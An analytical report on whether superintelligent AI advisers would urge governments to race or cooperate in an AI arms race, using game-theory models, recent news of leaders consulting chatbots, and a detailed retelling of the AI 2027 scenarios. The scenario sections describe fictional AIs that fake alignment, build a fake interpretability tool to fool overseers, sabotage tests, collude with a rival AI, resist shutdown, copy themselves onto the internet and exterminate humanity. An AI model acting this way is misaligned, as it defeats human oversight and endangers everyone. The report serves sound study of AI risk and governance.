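# Would superintelligent advisers recommend racing or cooperation in an AI arms race?

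## What is being asked of an AI adviser

An AI arms race is a contest in which states speed up the development of artificial intelligence because each fears that a rival will get there first. *AI Racing*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, says that every competitor has an incentive to advance, even if all of them would be better off had nobody advanced. Strategists worry most about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Governments may get highly capable AI advisers while the race is still under way, and may ask them how to conduct it. In this report, a superintelligent adviser is an AI system that is far better than the best human experts at strategy, forecasting and persuasion, and that makes recommendations while humans formally decide.

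Suppose a prime minister asks an AI that can out-think her whole staff whether to speed up AI development, hold back or negotiate with a rival state. Her intelligence service's best guess is that her country's leading laboratory is eight months ahead of the rival's. Her engineers can build a much more capable system this year but cannot promise to control it. The rival has hinted that it might talk. She will sign the order herself, but her staff can check the AI's reasoning only by asking the same AI to explain further.

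People worried about an AI arms race before any AI system could advise on one. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) treats AI as something governments compete for and does not consider it as an adviser to them. Tomasik argued that the armed forces of powerful countries would not leave advanced AI in private hands indefinitely, and that hostility between states would tempt them to cut corners on safety. He listed remedies such as better verification, stronger international institutions and better game theory. He also cited the doubts of the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who found no agreement that had stopped a technological change the United States both wanted and was able to pursue. Tomasik wondered whether writing about the race might start it sooner.

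### Three possible recommendations

An all-out race means moving as fast as possible and doing safety work only where it causes no delay. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission came close to proposing this in a 2024 report, where it urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). Katzke and Futerman also point out that most American politicians at the time wanted only a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without rushing to superintelligence.

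In a limited race, the state stays ahead of its rival but uses part of its lead for safety work, or it races only up to a stated danger threshold. For example, the prime minister might use five months of her eight-month lead for testing, or she might order her laboratory not to build systems that can improve themselves without human help.

Under a verified agreement, both sides limit their AI development and each can check that the other is complying. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project sets out "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down, work in the open and spread AI's benefits widely. People who recommend such an agreement usually also recommend defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies (cyber defence, biosecurity, resilience) ahead of those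 that attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr combines restraint with resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

An adviser does not have to choose one of these permanently. A government can race while its diplomats negotiate, and a publicly announced threshold is already partly an offer to the other side.

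### What the answer depends on

An adviser's recommendation depends heavily on its client, the person or body whose interests it should serve. In a numerical example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a Chinese loss of control. A government that puts its own survival above everything will build, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than the 20% chance it faces by holding back.

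Now give the same numbers to an adviser whose client is humanity, and suppose that this client cares only about whether the species survives. If Chinese engineers also had a one-in-ten chance of losing control, holding back would carry a 2% risk to human survival, against 10% for building. The advice flips, although no fact about the race has changed. (A client that also dreaded permanent foreign domination would land somewhere in between.)

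An adviser may also be misaligned, meaning that its real goals differ from those its client or developer intended. It could slant its advice toward them, and the client's staff might not notice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested something similar on a small scale. Fifty practitioners of causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and then recommended a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, and again at the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants did not know this. They chose the option the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's talking points when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

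That trial concerned data analysis, with honest arguments on both sides, and a coin flip decided the leans, which served no hidden purpose. It cannot show whether advisers will have bad goals. It does suggest that an expert can pass on a lean, whatever its origin, in a form that looks like the expert's own judgement.

The adviser also needs facts about the race, including the true size of the lead, how the rival perceives it, whether inspectors could find a hidden project, and how likely engineers are to lose control of what they build. Intelligence alone does not supply these facts. Even a brilliant adviser can have poor information about a secret laboratory, though it may be better than its client at judging how poor that information is.

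The advice also depends on how well the adviser reasons. The forum post *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, from February 2026, suggests that AI systems with good enough strategic judgement might realise that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, and might help humans arrange a pause. It concedes that the plan backfires if the systems are misaligned, because better strategy would then help them seize power. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber is hopeful about advisers with reliable, shared methods for finding the truth. He expects that such advisers would spot existential risks and help people coordinate against them.

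Distinguishing these four is useful because they call for different remedies. If one adviser recommends racing and another recommends negotiating, better satellite pictures will resolve their disagreement only if it is about the facts.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of the prime minister's position. In both, each of two states chooses between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will do. Each cell below gives State A's payoff and then State B's, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are made up for illustration.

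The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 5 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both states race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained. Trust does not help, because the surer A is that B will hold back, the more A expects to gain by racing. An adviser that served A alone and knew only these payoffs would have to recommend racing. Its recommendation could change if the game changed, for instance by adding a penalty for cheating or repeated rounds in which each state can punish the other's earlier moves.

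In the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint to everything else but races if it expects the other to race:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best choice depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B restrains:

- Restraint gives A an average of 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*.
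- Racing gives A an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2.

Restraint is better for A when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* is above two thirds. At 60% confidence, A should race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and restraint has 2.4. At 70%, it should hold back (2.8 for restraint, 2.7 for racing). So a state can prefer peace to victory and still race, just because it isn't confident enough that the other side will hold back.

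Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable in this game, because neither side gains by switching alone. Inspections help by raising *p*, and defences help by making it less harmful to be the only one who restrains. If good defences raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, restraint gives A 3*p* + 1, and the confidence A needs to choose restraint drops from two thirds to one half. This is one reason proposals for an agreement tend to come with proposals for stronger defences.

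### Decisive strategic advantage and loss of control

Which table fits an AI race depends mostly on the value of racing alone, and two ideas pull that value in opposite directions.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The prospect of one makes racing alone look like a 5. Katzke and Futerman use a narrower term, decisive military advantage, and say superintelligence would have to meet two conditions to provide one. First, it would have to bring a very rapid or sudden leap in military capability. If the gains were gradual, rivals could keep up by building their own systems, or see the danger in time to interfere. Second, it would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. A superintelligence that made a country enormously rich would not qualify if enemy submarines could still destroy that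 country's cities.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their own ends and humans can no longer correct or stop them. Katzke and Futerman describe how this could happen. A system with great military value would probably pursue goals on its own. Its developers would have to specify those goals correctly, and even then training might instil different ones. A capable system could then seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree about it.

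Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overwhelm every rival would probably come from an abrupt rise in capability, which would leave engineers the least time to work out how to control it. Racing makes this worse by drawing effort away from control research. They also see a danger that racing will lead to war or concentrate power at home, and they conclude that states which understand these dangers are in a trust dilemma.

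Two advisers with the same estimate of the danger could disagree about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because one ranks human extinction below national defeat and the other treats them as equals. Suppose that, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state that races alone loses control with probability *q*. If losing control is worth 0, the same as being left behind, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *q*), which falls below the 3 for mutual restraint once *q* passes 40%. Few governments would believe the risk is that high. But if losing control is worth −10 because it kills everyone, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, and the threshold drops to about 13%. Above that threshold, racing is no longer the better reply to a rival that holds back.

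### How governments use AI for advice now

In late 2026 governments already use AI for analysis, and some leaders consult it themselves. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA plans to have "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, the assistants will help to draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while humans will still make the important decisions. The agency is also under pressure to compete, and its director, John Ratcliffe, said that it could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

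The best-known presidential cases are less clear. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) relays a TIME magazine report that Donald Trump asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat* adds that the story comes from one person who was at the meeting, about a month before the operation. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would celebrate. TIME's account doesn't indicate that Grok recommended the capture. InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026) reports that two leading House Democrats have since asked the White House to preserve officials' prompts and the chatbots' answers.

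In South Korea, President Lee Jae Myung published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a dispute over who should attend Cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. According to the Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026), opposition politician Na Kyung-won replied that Gemini had warned her of a threat to the agencies' neutrality and that Lee had framed his question to get the answer he wanted. Yarhi-Milo (2026) raises the same concern in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, fearing that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis.

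The reported uses are drafting, looking things up and guessing at the public mood, which is far from what the prime minister's adviser is asked to do. None of these episodes put the choice between racing and restraint to a machine, though researchers have put such choices to language models in tests, and the AI 2027 scenario imagines governments that take strategic advice from much stronger systems. The bigger difference is who can check the answer. Na could put her own question to Gemini and argue with the result. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) wants powerful people to work inside a network that holds them to account, and wants somebody to check the sources an AI mentions. That works as long as the people in the network can follow the argument. If the adviser could out-think all of them, they could still check its sources, but they might not be able to tell whether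 the advice followed from those sources.

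## What AI advisers tell governments in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known story about governments that take advice from an AI they cannot check. It follows the development of AI step by step to superintelligence and then splits into two endings. In both, AI systems advise the American and Chinese governments about the race between them, and the race stops when the two countries sign a treaty that their AIs designed. Almost everyone dies in one ending, while most people live in peace and comfort in the other.

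Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they threw away many drafts. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. Then they returned to an earlier point in the story and wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control.

By autumn 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, but there are inconclusive signs that it is working against the company. It does better on some safety tasks when engineers add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception more than its work requires. After a whistleblower leaks these findings, a committee of company managers and government officials must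 decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Some researchers want to stop, while others warn that a pause would give up America's lead. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending.

### The race ending

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which means gathering power and resources and removing threats. OpenBrain thinks Agent-5 is an assistant that follows the company's written rules.

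Agent-5 first has to win the committee's trust. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It builds a fake tool for inspecting AI thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Then it shows the committee what it could do with more freedom, including untraceable cyberattacks on China and a decisive victory in the arms race. The committee is delighted and agrees to give it that freedom.

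Meanwhile, China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. He fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. OpenBrain's human leaders ask the President why he should stop when he is winning, and he turns the offer down. Agent-5 never argues against the treaty. It may not need to, because the committee already believes that Agent-5 is safe and that victory is close.

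By December 2027 Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to Cabinet officials, powerful members of Congress and military leaders. Most of its influence comes from ordinary lobbying, such as telling a politician that a certain senator would support a plan in return for help with something else. A few critics notice that its advice "arguably downplays" arguments for actions against its interests. Their evidence is thin, since an adviser can leave out a good argument without lying, and other people dismiss them as conspiracy theorists.

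In AI 2027, officials rely on Agent-5 because it explains complicated issues and finds strategies better than any human they could hire. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose not to give it the power to talk anyone into anything, and they think the plot would still work if it were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

In early 2028 DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two have different goals but agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can supply weapons that can resist anything China produces. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States.

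The generals overcome their reluctance to take humans out of military decisions. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI runs the new factories, which are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. Some of the new capacity goes to weapons, but most goes to building more factories.

In 2029 the same advisers help to make peace between the two governments, which agree to end the build-up. The AIs propose the central term of the agreement, under which each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that will supposedly want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the replacement. But Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of its two misaligned predecessors and no longer has a rival. It waits until it is very likely to win, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

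| What Agent-5 urges | What officials expect to get | What the AIs get |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomy for itself (2027) | Victory over China | Less human control |
| A military build-up (2028) | Protection from Chinese weapons | Factories, robots and a role in the military |
| A peace settlement (2029) | An end to the arms race | A shared successor with no rival |

Agent-5 advises a build-up in 2028 and peace in 2029, but its goal stays the same. The build-up gives the AIs factories and robots that governments probably wouldn't have handed over so quickly in peacetime. A war would then put those gains at risk, and neither AI wants to fight the other. Agent-5 also cares more about reliability than speed, so a slow and peaceful route to power suits it.

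An official could not have judged Agent-5's loyalty by whether its advice was hawkish or conciliatory. An honest adviser might also have recommended the build-up if China really had been preparing a first strike, and the peace talks a year later. To tell an honest adviser from a disloyal one, the official would have needed independent evidence about the Chinese weapons and the goals of Consensus-1, but by then the AIs were the main source of information about both.

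### Safer-3's advice in the slowdown ending

After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and it brings in outside researchers. They catch Agent-4 lying about its research and shut it down. OpenBrain then builds a new series of AIs, starting with Safer-1, which reasons in plain English so that staff can follow its thinking. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without being noticed. Staff can also follow the reasoning of its successor, Safer-2, which is aligned.

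OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. To compensate, the President uses emergency powers to transfer most of the computing power of the other leading American AI companies to OpenBrain, which ends up with five times as much as DeepCent. China fears that it will fall permanently behind. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Their engineers think that verification could work, but the governments do nothing because neither is convinced that it would expose cheating and neither wants to be seen giving in.

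Safer-3 arrives in February 2028. It is better than the top human experts at nearly every mental task, and 400,000 copies of it run at 75 times human speed. OpenBrain's chief executive discusses most of his decisions with it, and the President asks it about geopolitics. When they ask for help in charting a path forward, it describes three strategies:

- **Do nothing.** If the United States holds its AIs back while China lets its own improve themselves and puts them to work in the army and the economy, China will gain an overwhelming advantage.
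- **Race hard.** The United States could eventually build a large enough lead to defeat China militarily, or to destroy it from within without firing a shot. But China might realise what was happening and go to war first, possibly with nuclear weapons. It is already making vague threats.
- **Make a deal.** A compromise could give each side most of what it wants, avoid the risk of war and allow more time to manage the transition to advanced AI.

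Safer-3 does not say which of these options it would choose. Its reasons seem to favour a deal, the only one it describes without a drawback. A deal could also slow the spread of AI through society and direct more of it to peaceful uses. Safer-3 is still unsure whether an unforeseen problem could cause humans to lose control of its successors, and it thinks more time would reduce that risk.

The President consults his human advisers and the committee, then decides to race. He hopes that China will not fight, or that the two countries can reach a deal before a war turns nuclear. DeepCent-1 makes similar arguments in Beijing, and both countries announce special zones for robot factories.

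Safer-3, an aligned adviser with superhuman judgement, helps set out the options, but the government still chooses the most dangerous one. The President's decision depends on how China will react, which Safer-3 should be able to predict better than he can. But he never asks Safer-3 for the odds of war, and it doesn't offer them unprompted.

Safer-3 also doesn't list a limited race as an option. OpenBrain has just run one. It gave up its lead to make its AI safer, then used its extra computing power to get ahead again. Once "do nothing" means being overtaken, a president who distrusts China has only one option left that doesn't require China's cooperation.

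### The summit and the secret bargain

Safer-4 is much more intelligent than any human in every field. The human safety researchers cannot keep up with it, and AIs wrote most of the case that it is aligned. Some of the researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The story includes no advice from Safer-4 about whether OpenBrain should continue.

In June 2028 the two governments hold a summit. Safer-4 advises some American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats say they can prove it if China gives them access to the model, but China suspects a trick and refuses.

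The Americans then offer tests, designed by Safer-4, that China can run in its own data centres. Older Chinese models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has in effect been running security at those data centres. The American warning is true in the story, but China cannot tell whether advice from a rival's AI is sound or meant to weaken China, and the talks go nowhere.

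In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits, in a form it could later deny, that it is completely misaligned, does not care about China, and wants resources for endless research. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment succeeded and that it hopes one day to help Americans and their allies fill the universe with utopian colonies.

Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 bargain quickly. Because the United States is stronger, Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do almost anything it likes on Earth, and will even allow the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for a few extra per cent of the space resources.

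The AIs then write a public treaty as cover for the private one. Under its terms, they will design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce their agreement, and hardware that can run nothing else. Both countries will replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation truthfully to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about an acceptable peace treaty. Both governments accept because the AIs convince them that verification will work, and because people are uneasy about the speed of progress and want a deal.

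In 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows. Countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

An inspector would find this treaty much like the one in the race ending. In both, the countries swap their old chips for new ones that run Consensus-1, and monitors confirm the swap. The treaties differ in the AI's goals, which monitors cannot establish by confirming which AI is running.

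Safer-4 is loyal to the American leadership. China's leaders sign away their own power without knowing it, and the public in both countries hears only the cover story. An adviser serving humanity as a whole would have had reason to object to parts of this deal.

The ending could also encourage leaders to race first and negotiate later, because the United States gets excellent terms after building up its strength. That result depends on China not going to war in the spring of 2028. The President gambled on this, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a story in which the gamble succeeded.

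### A later scenario with more competitors

A follow-up written at the start of 2026, with help from Kokotajlo and others on his team, changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down by humans. The two competitors merge, and their AI, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned.

Agent-4 helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and forms an alliance with the leading Chinese AI, which becomes Deep-2. After the President orders its shutdown, Agent-4 leaks itself onto the open internet and offers to help the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance, and that countries which turn down its help will fall behind. This persuades more than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, because their fear of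 the United States is reasonable. They refuse an American inspection scheme and cautiously begin to use Agent-4.

In December 2027 Iranian drones hit one of the merged company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them not to. It argues that dismissing such threats might normally be rational, but that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of them and do not fear retaliation as human leaders do. Elara-3 says the United States is in a good position to make a deal and should make one, and the government listens. Safer-3 had only listed a deal among the options.

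Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they approach Elara-3 to bargain. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get half of the resources in space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, while the other two tell their governments only about the arms-control treaty.

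Under the public treaty, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, which makes it impossible to train new models. Inspectors from several countries work inside the data centres, while intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing power below 5% of the total. The economy suffers badly, and some people want to abandon the deal. All the AIs, including the misaligned ones, advise their governments to keep to it. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on development has replaced the ban.

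The lead author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty upholding many nations' interests. Both ran into problems, and he was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending. He could not say whether this reflected a lack of imagination or something real about the problem. He had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and two of that story's authors helped choose the plot, so the resemblance is weak evidence that real AIs would strike such a bargain.

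### Objections to the stories

Max Harms argues in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that only the race ending is realistic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay as his personal view. Harms admires the project and shares its fear of catastrophe, but he thinks the slowdown ending depends on too many unlikely events.

He doubts that Agent-4 would wait for the committee's decision. It would have read *AI 2027* and known that humans might shut it down, so it would escape from its data centres and prepare to retaliate if they did. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought escape was possible but less likely, because getting caught would be too great a risk for a misaligned AI, though they admit that they could be wrong. The follow-up scenario comes close to his view. In it, Agent-4 escapes and humanity still gets a deal, but on much worse terms.

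Harms also doubts that a slowdown by the United States and China alone would hold. He argues that if one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, but that it would be extremely hard to achieve. He expects the United States and China to cheat by continuing research in secret. An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that a little cheating need not ruin an agreement in the short run, because a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. But it acknowledges that a complete shutdown of AI chips would eventually favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying. The argument also fails if researchers find ways to make progress with far less computing power, which Harms thinks plausible.

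He still doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as the leaders in the slowdown ending do. He thinks leaders who have spent their lives managing people would probably ask for better oversight of the AI, even though they would need a fundamentally different kind of AI. If he is right, even an honest adviser's warning might have little effect.

Kokotajlo and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call their assumptions about technical safety in the slowdown ending optimistic and do not endorse many of its characters' choices, but they think slowing down was better than racing. Their own recommendations differ from both endings, and Kokotajlo has since set them out in Plan A.

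Harms, the most prominent sceptic of AI 2027 discussed here, agrees with the scenario about the AIs' treaty and also expects misaligned advisers to end up recommending peace. He thinks advanced AIs would mostly see open war as a poor option, and that superintelligences could probably design a joint successor to divide the resources fairly between them. He finds it plausible that the United States and China would sign an AI-assisted treaty in 2028, a year earlier than in the scenario's race ending.

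Other critics reject the scenario's premises. Some doubt that AI can speed up AI research as quickly as the plot requires. Others object that the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings while the American one has a chance of being safe, which makes American victory and human safety look like the same goal. In the slowdown ending, though, the difference arises because DeepCent, which is behind and can't slow down without losing more ground, adopts a quick safety fix and hopes it works. If China had the lead, the American AI could be the dangerous one for the same reason.

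Vice President JD Vance told the interviewer Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Kokotajlo has said that the story shows an incompetent government controlled by corporate lobbyists, and that a competent one would behave differently.

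*AI 2027* describes a coherent sequence of events in which a misaligned adviser recommends an arms race and then a peace treaty without any change in its goals, but a scenario cannot show how likely such a sequence is. If a plot needs eight events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has only about a 17% chance. Harms considers the scenario's dates too early because it leaves out the wars, scandals and other surprises that usually cause delays.

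The advice is especially hard to predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. They prepared partly by running tabletop exercises, and Harms has asked Kokotajlo to publish statistics on how those games turned out. The statistics would show how often human players expect AIs to bargain or to betray their clients, but a real superintelligence might see options that no player had thought of.

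## The case for an all-out race

In *AI 2027*, the President decides to race even though his loyal AI, Safer-3, never recommends it. An equally loyal and capable adviser might have recommended it. The case for an all-out race rests on four premises: a small lead grows once AI does AI research, the winner may gain a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can confirm that a rival is holding back, and a rival's victory would be permanent. People who accept all four can favour racing as self-defence, without any wish to conquer.

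### How a small lead could become permanent

*Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024), is the best-known version of this argument. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people, as early as 2027. He thought AGI would speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Those systems would accelerate every field of science and technology, giving their owner a large military lead over everyone else.

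A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI speeds up research. Suppose the prime minister's laboratory, eight months ahead of its rival, builds an AI that makes research ten times as fast. By the time the rival has a similar AI, her laboratory has done 80 months' worth of ordinary research, or nearly seven years. The rival is still eight months behind on the calendar, but the gap between the two countries' systems has grown tenfold. If she had paused for those eight months, the two laboratories would have begun the faster research from the same point.

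Aschenbrenner also feared that if China reached superintelligence first, it could set up a stable totalitarian regime worldwide. Countries have often recovered from lost wars, but they might never recover under a regime with superintelligent police and no foreign enemies, so a loyal adviser would also have to count the loss to every later generation.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects racing but gives two more arguments for it. If AI can cure diseases and make people much richer, each year of delay postpones those benefits. Slowing down might also do little for safety, because researchers may need powerful AI systems, both to study and as research assistants, to learn how to control them.

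Aschenbrenner called controlling AI much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure could be catastrophic. He also complained that American laboratories were losing their secrets to China through poor security. He wanted a great deal of work on both problems, so he was not quite asking for an all-out race. An adviser could accept his premises and still recommend one if it decided that there was no time for that work.

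In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the essay with later events and finds it more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The US government made commercial deals and loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security. His computing forecasts may be good evidence that AI will advance quickly, but the case for racing also depends on forecasts of what governments will do.

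### What American officials say

All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation is a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating so that it would have national priority. They defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

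Commissioner Michael Kuiken explained his reasons in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. When the interviewer asked about loss of control, he acknowledged risks along the way and said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. His answer gives a reason to prefer American control, but it doesn't show that either government could control AGI.

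The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence "threadbare". In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz repeats the complaint that the commissioners cited no evidence that Beijing was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Kuiken's warning about surprises partly answers this, because a secret project would leave little evidence. But a government that reasons this way will race against any rival, even one that isn't racing. A good adviser could at least estimate the probability that the rival is racing instead of assuming it.

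Vice President Vance raised the same worry when asked about pausing once AI already seems to be getting out of control, saying that China might not pause too.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. President Trump rejected the idea, as *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported two days later. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He added that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also called the companies' concerns a hoax and said robots were not going to take over the world. His former AI adviser David Sacks told companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission.

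The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that Trump also described a conspiracy against AI and data centres that would benefit only China. It adds that his administration accepts some safety measures. In June he signed an order that lets developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing before release, but it creates no licensing system.

Trump claims both that winning is everything and that AI will not take over. If he is right about takeover, anyone who prefers their own country's victory should race. It is harder to advise a client who thinks the danger is real and that the rival will race anyway.

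### When racing is worth the risk

Let the prime minister's own victory be worth 1 and loss of control 0. Let *v* be the value she puts on a victory by her rival, so that *v* = 0 means it would be as bad as loss of control and *v* = 1 means it would be as good as winning. She expects the rival to race whatever she does. The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

- If she races, there is a 30% risk that somebody loses control of superintelligence. If nobody does, she has an 80% chance of winning.
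- If she holds back, the risk is 20%, because the rival is still racing. If nobody loses control, she has a 40% chance of winning.

The two choices are then worth:

- Racing: 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) = 0.56 + 0.14*v*
- Holding back: 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*) = 0.32 + 0.48*v*

They are equal when 0.24 = 0.34*v*, which makes *v* about 0.71. Below that value she should race.

| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Racing | Holding back |
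|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The result is quite favourable to racing. Even if the prime minister thought that a rival's victory was half as good as her own and that racing raised the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, a loyal adviser should tell her to race. An adviser whose client cared only about human survival would set *v* at 1 and recommend holding back.

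The next table changes one probability at a time by ten percentage points, each time in the direction that favours holding back.

| Change | Racing is better while *v* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Racing gives a 70% chance of winning, not 80% | 0.63 |
| Holding back gives a 50% chance of winning, not 40% | 0.62 |
| Holding back carries a 10% risk of loss of control, not 20% | 0.50 |
| Racing carries a 40% risk of loss of control, not 30% | 0.44 |

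The answer depends most on the risk of losing control while racing. If racing added no risk, the break-even point would rise to 1, and the prime minister should race even if she only slightly preferred her own victory to a rival's. She should hold back if racing carried a risk above 60%, even if she thought a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction.

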